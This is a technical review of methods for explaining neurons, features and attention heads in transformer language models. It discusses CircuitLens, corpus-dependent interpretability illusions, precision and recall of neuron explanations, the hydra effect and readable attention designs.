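Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, sorted texts in this way for raw neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, two model families that are now several years old. They studied next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match the embedding of one token. If v is a neuron's output weights and e_t is the embedding of token t, the neuron's score is the largest value of v · e_t over the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons with the highest scores in each of the last five layers. For each neuron, they did the following:

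1. They ran the model on 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a public collection that includes code, books and academic papers, and kept the 20 prompts that activated the neuron most.
2. They shortened each prompt from the beginning, keeping at least 80% of the neuron's activation.
3. They computed a head attribution score for every earlier head, which is the dot product of the head's output and the neuron's input weights. A head counted as active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.
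4. They took heads that were active on 25–75% of the prompts and asked GPT-4 to explain what distinguished the prompts where the head was active.

One neuron predicts "as". An attention head that feeds into it was active on "as early as" and "as high as", but not on "such as" or "so long as". Another neuron predicts "number". One head activates it in rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and a different head activates it in identifiers, such as "passport number". A list of the texts that activate this neuron most would mix the two uses.

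To test an explanation, Neo and colleagues collected ten new prompts that strongly activated the neuron, from a separate part of the Pile. GPT-4 saw only the explanation and had to say whether the head would be active on each prompt. The score was

```
score = ½ × ( TP / (TP + FP)  +  TN / (TN + FN) )
```

TP and TN count the correct "active" and "inactive" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. The two terms measure how often GPT-4 was right when it answered "active" and when it answered "inactive", although the paper calls them the true positive and true negative rates. Answers that ignore the text would score about 0.5 on average.

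The mean score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575. Giving GPT-4 10 prompts (0.571) or 30 prompts (0.565) to explain instead of 20 made little difference. The scores were significantly better than a random baseline, but a typical explanation was only slightly better than guessing. The formula can also give poor predictions a high score. If a head is active on six of the ten prompts and GPT-4 answers "active" only once, correctly, the score is ½ × (1/1 + 4/9) = 0.72, although GPT-4 missed five of the six active prompts.

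GPT-4 did worst on heads that were active when a phrase was about to repeat. Each prompt repeated a different phrase, so the prompts had no words in common, and GPT-4 gave vague explanations or attributed the activity to the length of the text.

Neo and colleagues also set single heads to zero and measured the probability of the neuron's token. The probability fell more on prompts where the head was active than on other prompts, although the drops were small, possibly because other heads have the same effect. The head therefore helps to predict the token in those contexts, but its effect may reach the prediction without passing through the neuron.

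All of the prompts strongly activated the neuron, so the explanations cover only how those prompts differ and don't describe when the neuron is off. The attribution score also combines what a head copied from all positions, so GPT-4 had to guess which words the head had attended to.

### Keeping only the words that mattered

CircuitLens finds those words by splitting each attention head's contribution by source position. It is the companion method to WeightLens for features that depend on context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed it in 2025 for transcoder features and tested it on Gemma 2 2B.

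CircuitLens starts with 100 texts per feature, drawn from the whole range of activations. Because weak activations are far more common than strong ones, the method sorts all activations into 20 bins by strength and gives each activation a weight of 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of activations in its bin. A bin with 10,000 activations then has a total weight of about 2.5 and a bin with 10 has about 1.3, so the method is only about twice as likely to select from the larger bin, even though it holds a thousand times as many activations.

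For each text, the method computes how much each earlier token contributed through each head, with attention frozen. It keeps the unusually large contributions and masks the rest of the text. This leaves a short pattern made up of the token on which the feature fired and the tokens that helped activate it through attention.

One feature in layer 12 fires on mentions of people and things, but the tokens it fires on have nothing obvious in common. The patterns show that each mention refers to something already named in the text, or has a marker such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

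The method then groups the texts by circuit. For each text, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed strongly, pairing each head with how far back it read. It drops contributors that appear in only a few texts and compares the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. If one text's list is {A, B, C} and another's is {A, B, D}, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. A standard clustering algorithm groups similar texts and sets outliers aside. A language model describes each group from its patterns and then merges the descriptions into one.

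Grouping texts can help because a list of top activations could easily miss one of the groups. For example, one layer-21 feature fires on words such as "our", "in" and "the" in a group of texts about anatomy, where it helps the model predict a body part. In another group, its inputs come from features for dashes and hyphenated expressions.

The number of groups depends partly on the settings, so separate groups don't prove that a feature has separate meanings. At one setting, the algorithm splits a feature for colours into a group for white clothes and a group for green or black boxes and bags, and treats white flowers and a grey mouse as outliers. A looser setting puts them all in one group, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider the clearer interpretation.

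They scored the descriptions with the same measures as for WeightLens. The fairest comparison is between CircuitLens and MaxAct* when both use the same 2.3 billion tokens and only the strongest activations. The table also includes CircuitLens with its own sampling method on a corpus of 24 million tokens. Some MaxAct* scores differ from those in the WeightLens comparison, apparently because the features tested were not all the same.

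| Measure | Method | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | CircuitLens, large corpus | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| | CircuitLens, small corpus | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| | MaxAct*, large corpus | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Responsiveness | CircuitLens, large corpus | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| | CircuitLens, small corpus | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
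| | MaxAct*, large corpus | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Purity | CircuitLens, large corpus | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| | CircuitLens, small corpus | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| | MaxAct*, large corpus | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

On the large corpus, CircuitLens had higher clarity than MaxAct* in all ten layers tested and higher responsiveness in eight. Its purity was higher in five layers and lower in the other five. Isolating the relevant words therefore makes it easier to write new texts that activate the feature, but it doesn't reliably produce a description that covers all of the feature's triggers.

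On the small corpus, responsiveness and purity were lower than those of MaxAct* in every layer. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that sampling the whole range gives a more faithful picture of a feature. These scores can't show whether that is true, because the small-corpus version changed both the sampling and the amount of text.

They report no results for raw neurons. Grouping might be harder for neurons because it relies on each text having only a few strong contributors, but many neurons are active at once.

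### The same unit in different corpora

A description can fit every text in one corpus and fail in another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for BERT, a 2018 model that turns sentences into vectors. The paper's "neurons" are the entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence, not hidden units of an MLP.

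They looked at the ten sentences with the highest values for each entry in four corpora. For entry 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, while those in novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and bags. An analyst with only one of these three corpora would have had a clear and confident explanation that failed on the other two.

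Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in 25 such sets of top sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which have no special role in the model. A readable pattern in the top ten texts is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern. On average, an entry had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

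The paper gives three causes. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so its extreme sentences differ from those of other corpora. Similar sentences lie close together, so the top sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. And people sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Some relationships between an entry's value and how often a token occurred held across corpora, but most of those found in one corpus did not. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each corpus into five bands by an entry's value and counted how often common tokens occurred in each band. Within a single corpus, the counts rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23–30% of the pairs of entry and token, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Counts did so in all four corpora for 1.9% of the pairs, where chance would produce almost none.

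Neo and colleagues suggest that their method may avoid the illusion because the Pile is diverse. Each set of top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and most came from three to five. This diversity helps only if all of a neuron's triggers activate it strongly enough to reach the top 20 prompts. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* selects the most influential features from a trace, then measures their activations on varied prompts deliberately written to isolate particular concepts.

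### The same problem in symbols, words and code

Corpora differ in many ways at once, so writing the same problem in several forms is a more controlled test. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models arithmetic problems as equations, word problems and Python code. They studied raw neurons in the later layers, at the last token before the answer.

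For each form, they replaced each neuron's activation in turn with its value from a different problem and ranked the neurons by how much this changed the model's answer. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. In Llama 3 8B, holding the shared neurons at their average activations made the answers much worse, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

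For problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, they then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Copying an activation sets the neuron's value directly and bypasses its inputs, so the result shows that the later layers can use these activations in either form, but not that the same kind of input drives the neurons in both forms. The copied activations also contained much of the answer, since a simple linear classifier could extract it from the residual stream at layer 19 and later.

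A separate analysis of what activates the neurons is more relevant to their inputs. For each form, Naganna and colleagues checked whether the problems that activated a neuron most followed a recognisable pattern, such as an operand within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. A neuron could have several such roles. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Operation | Neurons with the same roles in all three forms | Average overlap of roles between two forms |
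|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.67 |

The overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the neuron's two lists of roles. It was well above chance, and Naganna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic in these models is largely independent of form. But on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons kept exactly the same roles. A description based on equations would usually be partly right for code, but often incomplete or too broad.

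The figures may understate the agreement, because a neuron gains or loses a role when its match with a pattern crosses a fixed threshold. But they may overstate it for arithmetic neurons in general, because the analysis includes only neurons that ranked highly in all three forms. Naganna and colleagues did not test whether the attention heads that bring the operands to the last token are also the same.

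### Counting an explanation's mistakes

An explanation can serve as a classifier. It predicts that the neuron will fire on texts that fit the description and stay off on the others. One can then count two kinds of mistake:

```
precision = texts that fit and make the neuron fire / all texts that fit
recall    = texts that fit and make the neuron fire / all texts that make it fire
```

Low precision means the explanation is too broad, and low recall means it misses some of the neuron's triggers. The following invented counts are for the explanation "fires on British English". The edited texts are 100 pairs, each with the same sentence in British and American spelling.

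| Texts | British, fires | British, off | Other, fires | Other, off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 top-activating | 92 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 92% |
| 10,000 random | 120 | 480 | 80 | 9,320 | 20% | 60% |
| 200 edited | 70 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70% | 64% |

Every explanation has 100% precision on the top-activating texts, because the neuron fires on all of them. Even "fires on texts that contain a vowel" would get perfect scores. These texts can reveal triggers that an explanation misses, but not whether it is too broad.

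Among the random texts, the neuron is off on 480 of the 600 British ones. Counting correct predictions would hide this problem, because the explanation is right on 94.4% of the random texts. Predicting that the neuron never fires would be right on 98%.

Recall also depends on the mix of texts, so a recall figure means little unless the analyst names the corpus. In this corpus, 6% of the texts are British. If half were British, and the neuron's firing rate within each group stayed the same, precision would still be 20%, but recall would rise from 60% to 96%.

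The edited pairs test whether spelling affects the neuron. Suppose it fires on only the British version in 35 pairs, on both versions in 35, on only the American version in 5 and on neither in 25. In the 35 pairs where it fires on both, something other than the spelling must be enough to make it fire, perhaps a mention of London. The analyst could test this by changing "London" to "Boston" and keeping the spelling. Edited texts help identify causes, but they don't show how often those causes occur in ordinary text. An edit can also change more than intended, such as the number of tokens in a word.

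All of these figures depend on what counts as firing. Gibson avoided choosing a threshold by correlating predicted and true contributions instead.

### How the 2023 explanations performed

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of test to the explanations that Bills and colleagues had published for raw neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. The score measures how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from its explanation.

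To find explanations that were too broad, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. To find triggers that an explanation missed, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and asked the language model whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the test sets by hand and counted any activation above zero as firing.

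The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, so neurons didn't fire on about a third of the examples that fit their explanations, and about half of the examples on which they did fire didn't fit. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. The explanations did contain real information, since pairing them with random neurons lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to zero.

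The original scores missed these mistakes because they were based on only ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, so the explanation would almost always get a perfect score. If the test sentences instead came from a list of examples that fit the explanation, half would contain "2001" and the measured precision would be 50%.

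Among the 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so above 0.8 the original score gave little further guidance about which explanations to trust. It could still be useful in general, because all 300 explanations had high scores and a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect.

Many explanations were also too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% of the explanations in the full collection contain the phrase "related to". For example, someone has to decide whether pasta fits "pizza and related food items" before counting that explanation's mistakes.

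The results apply to one method of generating explanations and one older model. The test sentences don't reflect how often the words occur in natural text, so the neuron's behaviour in ordinary use could differ. Researchers can apply the design to newer models, although gated neurons would again need a nonzero threshold and a separate test for each sign.

### Changing activations inside the model

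Classification tests compare an explanation with the neuron's activations, but they don't show whether the rest of the model uses the neuron as the explanation describes. To test this, Huang and colleagues copied activations between prompts. For example, if a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001".

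They tested groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, the neurons with the best explanations had no more effect than random ones. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the relevant words had much stronger effects, so suitable neurons existed, but the explanations didn't identify them.

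Huang and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron was enough to change the answer. Arora and colleagues later found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that often changed which answer came first, so the earlier result does not hold for neurons in general. This test measures only a neuron's effect on the answer, so an explanation of the neuron's inputs may still be correct even if the neuron fails the test.

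A trace predicts which components influence which others. To check these predictions, Ameisen and colleagues changed the model's activations in the direction of one feature and measured the effects on other features and on the output. Across prompts, the effects generally agreed qualitatively with the traced graphs, with some deviations.

One can quantify such a comparison by ranking components by their traced influence, ranking them again by the effect of removing them, and correlating the two rankings. Suppose a trace ranks five inputs to a neuron in the order A, B, C, D, E, but removing each one gives the order B, A, C, E, D. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is then 0.8. A high value shows that the trace can identify the most important inputs, but not that it predicts the size of their effects correctly, because the correlation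 would be the same if every real effect were half as large as predicted.

The result also depends on how one removes a component. Suppose an input adds 0.5 to a neuron's pre-activation on every text. Setting the input to zero lowers the pre-activation on every text, but setting it to its average changes nothing. Zeroing tests whether the neuron depends on the input at all, while averaging tests whether variation in the input explains when the neuron fires. The second test is closer to the claim in a description of typical inputs. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* argues that the type of ablation determines the task being tested.

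Error nodes make a traced graph match the original model on its own prompt by design, so the graph's predictions about changes need to be tested. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point and less accurate further away. For example, the tangent to x² at x = 1 gives the correct value, 1, at that point, but at x = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4. Similarly, a graph can reproduce every activation on a prompt and still predict the wrong response to a change.

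Reconstruction errors can also compound across layers. When transcoder features replace all the MLPs, each layer receives a residual stream that contains the errors of the layers below, and the transcoders weren't trained on such inputs. For example, if each of 17 layers preserved 95% of a signal, only 42% would remain at the end.

The error nodes remove this problem on the original prompt, but they are constants. When a test changes an early feature, the real model's later MLPs may respond in ways that the transcoder doesn't capture, and the graph omits these responses. Predictions about a neuron one layer later are therefore more reliable than predictions about one ten layers later. Even a trace through raw neurons can fail when a change is large, because it still holds attention and normalisation constant.

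## Where does tracing fail when a signal passes through attention?

A trace with frozen attention gives the correct total for the text the analyst recorded it on, but it can credit the wrong inputs, or credit the right ones for reasons that hold only in that text. Several of these failures come from attention itself and would remain even if transcoders had no reconstruction error.

### Large inputs that cancel

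The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has a transcoder feature, number 1254, that fires strongly only on newlines. Its 50 strongest activations all fall inside repeated blocks of declarations, such as lists of class members in Java or C#. But the weights from tokens and positions into the feature make it look as if it responds to a place in the text, because the largest positive weights come from positions and the newline token's weight is one of many weak positive ones.

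Position reaches the feature along two paths. The direct path carries the position vector of the current token, and the attention path carries the position vectors of the tokens that the heads attend to. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position in 271 texts and found that they almost cancel. The regression line has a slope of −0.993 and an r² of 0.912, so when one path supplies one more unit, the other supplies about one unit less. The two inputs together never exceeded about 30% of the input required for the feature to fire. One plausible reason is that neighbouring positions have similar vectors in this model, so a head that reads nearby tokens picks up almost the same vector as the direct path and can subtract it.

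That leaves the current token and the other tokens that attention brings in. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to similar pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. But the other whitespace tokens have the feature's strongest negative direct weights, so they need much more evidence of code from attention before the feature fires.

In this example with invented numbers, the feature fires when its total input exceeds 5:

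| Current token | Token, direct | Position, direct | Position, attention | Other tokens, attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline in code | 0.3 | 8.0 | −7.5 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Tab in code | −4.0 | 8.0 | −7.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Newline in prose | 0.3 | 8.0 | −7.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The feature fires only in the first row. Ranking the contributions by size would put position first in every row, although position adds the same 0.5 each time and explains none of the differences between rows.

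The remedy is to add up each source's contributions along all paths before ranking the sources, and then to compare the totals across texts. A source whose total hardly changes acts as part of the bias. For inhibitors, the analyst must also calculate whether the unit would have fired without them. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness score makes this calculation, and it moves the newline and the whitespace tokens to the top of the list.

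They worked through this cancellation for one transcoder feature in a model that adds position vectors to the residual stream. Models with rotary attention don't add such vectors, so they can't have exactly this problem. But a raw neuron in those models could still receive contributions of opposite sign from the current token's embedding, one directly and the other through a head that attends to its own position.

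### Too many routes through the heads

Between two distant layers, a signal can pass through one head, through a chain of heads in successive layers, or through none. With 12 heads per layer and the option to skip each layer, there are 13 choices per layer:

| Attention layers between source and target | Possible routes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 13² = 169 |
| 3 | 13³ = 2,197 |
| 6 | 13⁶ ≈ 4.8 million |
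| 9 | 13⁹ ≈ 10.6 billion |

The last row applies to a neuron in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, counting layers from 0, when the source is a token embedding. The counts include the one route that skips every head. They exclude routes through MLPs and don't count routes through different positions separately, although a chain of two heads can pass through any position between the source and the target.

With attention and normalisation frozen, a single backward pass gives the total over all these routes, but dividing that total among them takes more computation. The total can also hide large contributions of opposite sign. If one route contributes +5 and another −4, the graph shows a connection of 1, and readers can't see from it that the second route could stop the unit from firing in a different text.

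Kamath and colleagues point out that cross-layer transcoders don't solve this problem. Their solution is to add checkpoints, sets of named units that every route has to pass through, so that no connection in the graph spans more than one attention layer. They experimented with three kinds:

1. Multi-token transcoders replace the attention layers. A combination of heads carries each of their features in one step, never in a chain.
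2. Sparse autoencoders describe the output of each attention layer, and their features become nodes in the graph alongside transcoder features.
3. Sparse autoencoders describe the whole residual stream at every layer, and the graph connects only features in adjacent layers.

They chose the third. With the other two, reconstruction errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

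Without a transcoder, connections through MLPs are no longer linear, so the graph has to approximate each MLP by its slope on the text under study. Suppose the MLP between two features has a single neuron, which outputs max(0, x − 1) when the source feature's activation is x. At x = 1.5, the neuron's output is 0.5 and its slope is 1. Multiplying activation by slope credits the source with 1.5, three times the neuron's output. At x = 0.9, the slope is 0 and the source gets no credit, although a slightly stronger activation would switch the neuron on. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such attributions may be uninterpretable or may apply only to the prompt that produced them.

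A trace from a raw neuron does not need the slope approximation until its second step, when it has to cross the MLP of the layer below. In a model where each layer runs attention before its MLP, only one attention block lies between the residual stream at the start of the layer and the neuron's input. With autoencoder features for the stream at the start of the layer, the neuron's pre-activation splits exactly into direct contributions, contributions through single heads, a constant and an error term.

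Lorsa is another sparse replacement for attention layers, in the same family as multi-token transcoders. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), Lorsa and transcoders together gave a clear graph of an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour involving transcoder features. Errors also have little room to accumulate across two layers, so the result doesn't address the problem that led Kamath and colleagues to reject such replacements.

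### Position and content under rotary encoding

Gibson's method for predicting how a neuron responds to the surrounding text requires a positional kernel, which is easy to find in a model that adds a distance penalty to its attention scores.

Rotary encoding works differently. It groups the entries of the query and key vectors into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the score:

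```
distance penalty:   score(t,s) = content + b(t − s)
rotary encoding:    score(t,s) = Σ_r m_r × cos( ω_r (t − s) + φ_r )
```

For each pair r, the rotation speed ω_r is fixed, but the amplitude m_r and the phase φ_r depend on the query and key vectors, and therefore on the tokens. *LLM Biases* (2026) derives this form and concludes that a clean positional factor is difficult to isolate. Two identical keys at different distances can get different scores, and distance alone doesn't determine which score is higher.

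For example, suppose a head has one pair, which turns by 1 radian (about 57°) per token, the fastest speed in the standard scheme. The current token is fixed. Tokens A and B both have an amplitude of 1, and their phases are 0° and 180°.

| Distance back | Score of A | Score of B | Attention to A, relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 6 tokens | 0.96 | −0.96 | 6.8 |

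The head attends more to B than to A at three tokens back, but more to A at six tokens back. With a distance penalty, the ratio in the last column would be the same at every distance, so one list of the tokens the head favors would work for the whole text.

Gibson illustrates the danger with a hypothetical head that attends to earlier copies of the current token at even positions and acts as an induction head at odd ones. Such a head would violate the common assumption in interpretability research that one can describe a head's function without reference to position. After a preliminary look at Pythia models, he could not rule out similar behavior. This is weak evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but a good reason to check a head's description before applying it at other distances.

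The strength of the positional signal also depends on content. *You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) points out that this strength scales with the lengths of the query and key vectors, so a head can have a strong preference for the previous token only if its content vectors are long or specially aligned. The paper proposes an additive position term instead, which keeps its strength even when the content match is weak or zero.

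Some rotary models rotate only part of each head's query and key dimensions. Pythia, for example, rotates a quarter of them. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the dimensions that don't rotate match content independently of position. An analyst can treat their share of the score as a content factor and limit the position-dependent analysis to the rest. Even in a fully rotated head, some pairs of dimensions turn very slowly. With 64 rotated dimensions and the standard speeds, the slowest pair turns by less than one degree over 100 tokens, so its contribution is almost independent of position over short distances.

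With rotary encoding, an analyst tracing a single text knows the distance between tokens and can apply the right rotation before splitting the score. To generalise beyond that text, the analyst could compute the head's token preferences separately at several distances and use a single kernel only if the ranking stays the same. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position in their induction example to future work. They expect it to matter, for instance, when a text mentions several names with titles and the model should use the most recent one.

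Another option is to change the architecture. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás et al., 2025) introduces an encoding that removes the entanglement between position and content. It did far better than rotary encoding on a test that requires looking something up by position alone or by content alone. Models using it also predicted music, genomic data and text better, and in language models the advantage persisted from 124 million to 774 million parameters. These results suggest that a model can separate position from content without performing worse. They don't show that explanations of a head would generalise better, and the new encoding doesn't help with models that already use rotary encoding.

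### Why first-layer results don't carry over

Gibson's formulas give each token a single content factor for a given current token. This works only in the first layer, because heads in later layers read vectors that earlier heads and neurons have already added to. There, "Scotland" can have a different content factor in a football report than in a legal judgment, which a table with one row per vocabulary token can't represent.

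What the head copies also changes. Multiplying token embeddings through the head's OV circuit still gives the embeddings' contribution, but the information that matters may have come from a neighbouring word, like the surname that Dunefsky and colleagues traced to a comma.

The argument for steady softmax denominators also becomes weaker. It relies on averaging many content factors that vary independently. If m positions share the attention equally and their content factors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the denominator is

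```
Var(D) = Var(c) × [ 1/m + ρ (1 − 1/m) ]
```

With 100 positions, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of D from 0.10 to 0.33 times that of a single content factor, and adding more positions can't bring it below about 0.32. Such correlations are likely in higher layers, because the broad heads in the first layer write similar summaries of the text at neighbouring positions. The shared part varies from text to text, so the denominator could be steady within each text and still differ too much between texts for one calibration text to be enough.

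Kamath and colleagues replace tokens with features and explain a higher head's attention by the features present at each position. But finding which features are present requires running the model up to that layer, so their method explains a response that the model has already partly computed. Gibson's method instead predicts the response from the words. He leaves extending it to deeper layers and to models with rotary encoding for future work.

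### Heads that compensate for each other

Testing a trace by removing a component can make an important head look unimportant, because later components respond to the change.

Kamath and colleagues ran into this problem in the "Aunt Sally" example, where they had to alter many heads to change the answer. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many alterations to get the same effect. They suggest that when one head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer starts to do so, but they leave a closer study to future work.

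Researchers call this the hydra effect, after McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared two measures of importance:

- The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else unchanged.
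- The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 increased its contribution to the answer. The late MLPs, which lower the top answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less when the attention layer that supported the answer was missing.

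In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer contributes 2.0 to the answer, replacing its output lowers the score by only about 0.6. An analyst who ranked layers by the drop would put this layer below one that contributes 0.8 and whose loss is not compensated for. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in later layers' direct effects. By that depth, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs rather than other attention layers.

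Earlier researchers suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, caused the effect. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components by accident and so favors redundancy, but they have not tested this.

Their experiments replaced whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution. They also found compensation, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts it more than made up for the missing head. An analyst therefore can't correct for it by adding a fixed percentage to every measured effect.

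Rushing and Nanda trace part of the effect to the final LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 3 at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has length 4. The whole stream has length 5. Without the head it has length 4, so every other contribution grows by 25%. Another part of the effect comes from a few neurons that normally cancel some of the head's contribution and cancel less when the head is missing.

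All of these experiments measured effects on the model's output. McGrath and colleagues list compensation for internal features as an open question, so how often it preserves a particular neuron's input is unknown. Heads in the neuron's own layer run in parallel, so they can't compensate when one of them is removed, and only the normalisation's divisor can change. The further back the altered component is, the more heads and neurons can respond before the signal reaches the neuron.

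The best available practice is to run the test twice, once with later attention patterns frozen and once with the model free to respond. If removing a head lowers the neuron's pre-activation in the frozen run but not in the free one, the head was a real input and something else replaced it. The frozen run is not an independent check of the trace, because the two must agree arithmetically if the analyst freezes everything the trace treated as constant. Editing the text is a useful third test, because the edit also changes the input to backup heads and keeps the model in a state that ordinary text can produce.

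Late MLPs raise a separate difficulty. McGrath and colleagues suggest that those that push down the leading answer may have no clear meaning in terms of the model's input, because they respond to the model's own computation. A neuron that fires whenever the model strongly favours some word would trace back to different input tokens in almost every text, so even correct traces would not show what the texts have in common.

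### Attention that is readable by design

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, tries to avoid part of the reconstruction problem by training models whose heads copy readable content. An ordinary head multiplies the stream at each position by its value weights, and the entries of the resulting vector, called value channels, have no fixed scale and usually no nameable meaning. In Oskin's simplest design, the membership head, a sigmoid function restricts each channel to the range from 0 to 1:

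```
v(s)    = sigmoid( W_V n(s) )
head(t) = W_O Σ_s A(t,s) v(s)
```

Each channel is then meant to indicate whether position s has some property, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A second design, the Boolean head, computes two such sets of values, a and b, and copies the products a × b ("a and b") and a × (1 − b) ("a and not b"). Neither design adds parameters.

The output matrix W_O stays unrestricted. Oskin first tried restricting the output instead of the values, by forcing each head's output to correspond to vocabulary tokens, but the heads learned to output a constant that matched the overall frequency of words. With the values restricted, two training penalties encourage readable channels. A sparsity penalty pushes values towards 0, and a crispness penalty, proportional to v(1 − v), pushes each value v towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Without the sigmoid that restricts the values, the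 model could lower the sparsity penalty without making the values sparser, by shrinking them and enlarging W_O to compensate.

A neuron's input from a head would become a sum over channels, each with a fixed virtual weight, so an analyst could see which properties the head passed on. But the sigmoid means that a head's OV circuit is no longer a single matrix, and each channel needs its own trace to explain what activates it. Interference weights could still connect channels to neurons whose function doesn't involve them. The queries, keys and softmax are the same as in an ordinary head, so the design doesn't explain why a head attended to one position over another.

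Oskin trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters and counted a channel as selective if its value varied between tokens and was within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of them. With the sparsity penalty alone, 44–62% of the channels in the modified heads were selective, depending on the design, compared with 38–59% under the other penalty settings. The share rose with depth and reached 70–95% in the deeper half of the network. One channel in the middle of a network responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "users" and "politicians".

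Only about half of the selective channels that Oskin sampled had a clear meaning, so a selective channel isn't necessarily interpretable. A channel can also count as selective because it is off almost everywhere. In the membership model with the highest score, only 0.1% of values were above 0.9, so its channels were almost never clearly on.

How much performance drops depends on how many heads use the new design. The table shows results on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage from its broader context. Lower perplexity is better.

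| Heads | Penalties | Selective channels | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | – | – | 25.4% | 109.4 |
| Half membership | both | 57% | 25.7% | 112.5 |
| All membership | both | 59% | 23.1% | 146.2 |
| All membership | sparsity | 44% | 21.4% | 189.6 |
| All membership | crispness | 46% | 22.2% | 209.6 |
| Half Boolean | sparsity | 60% | 27.3% | 94.4 |
| All Boolean | crispness | 56% | 23.7% | 144.4 |

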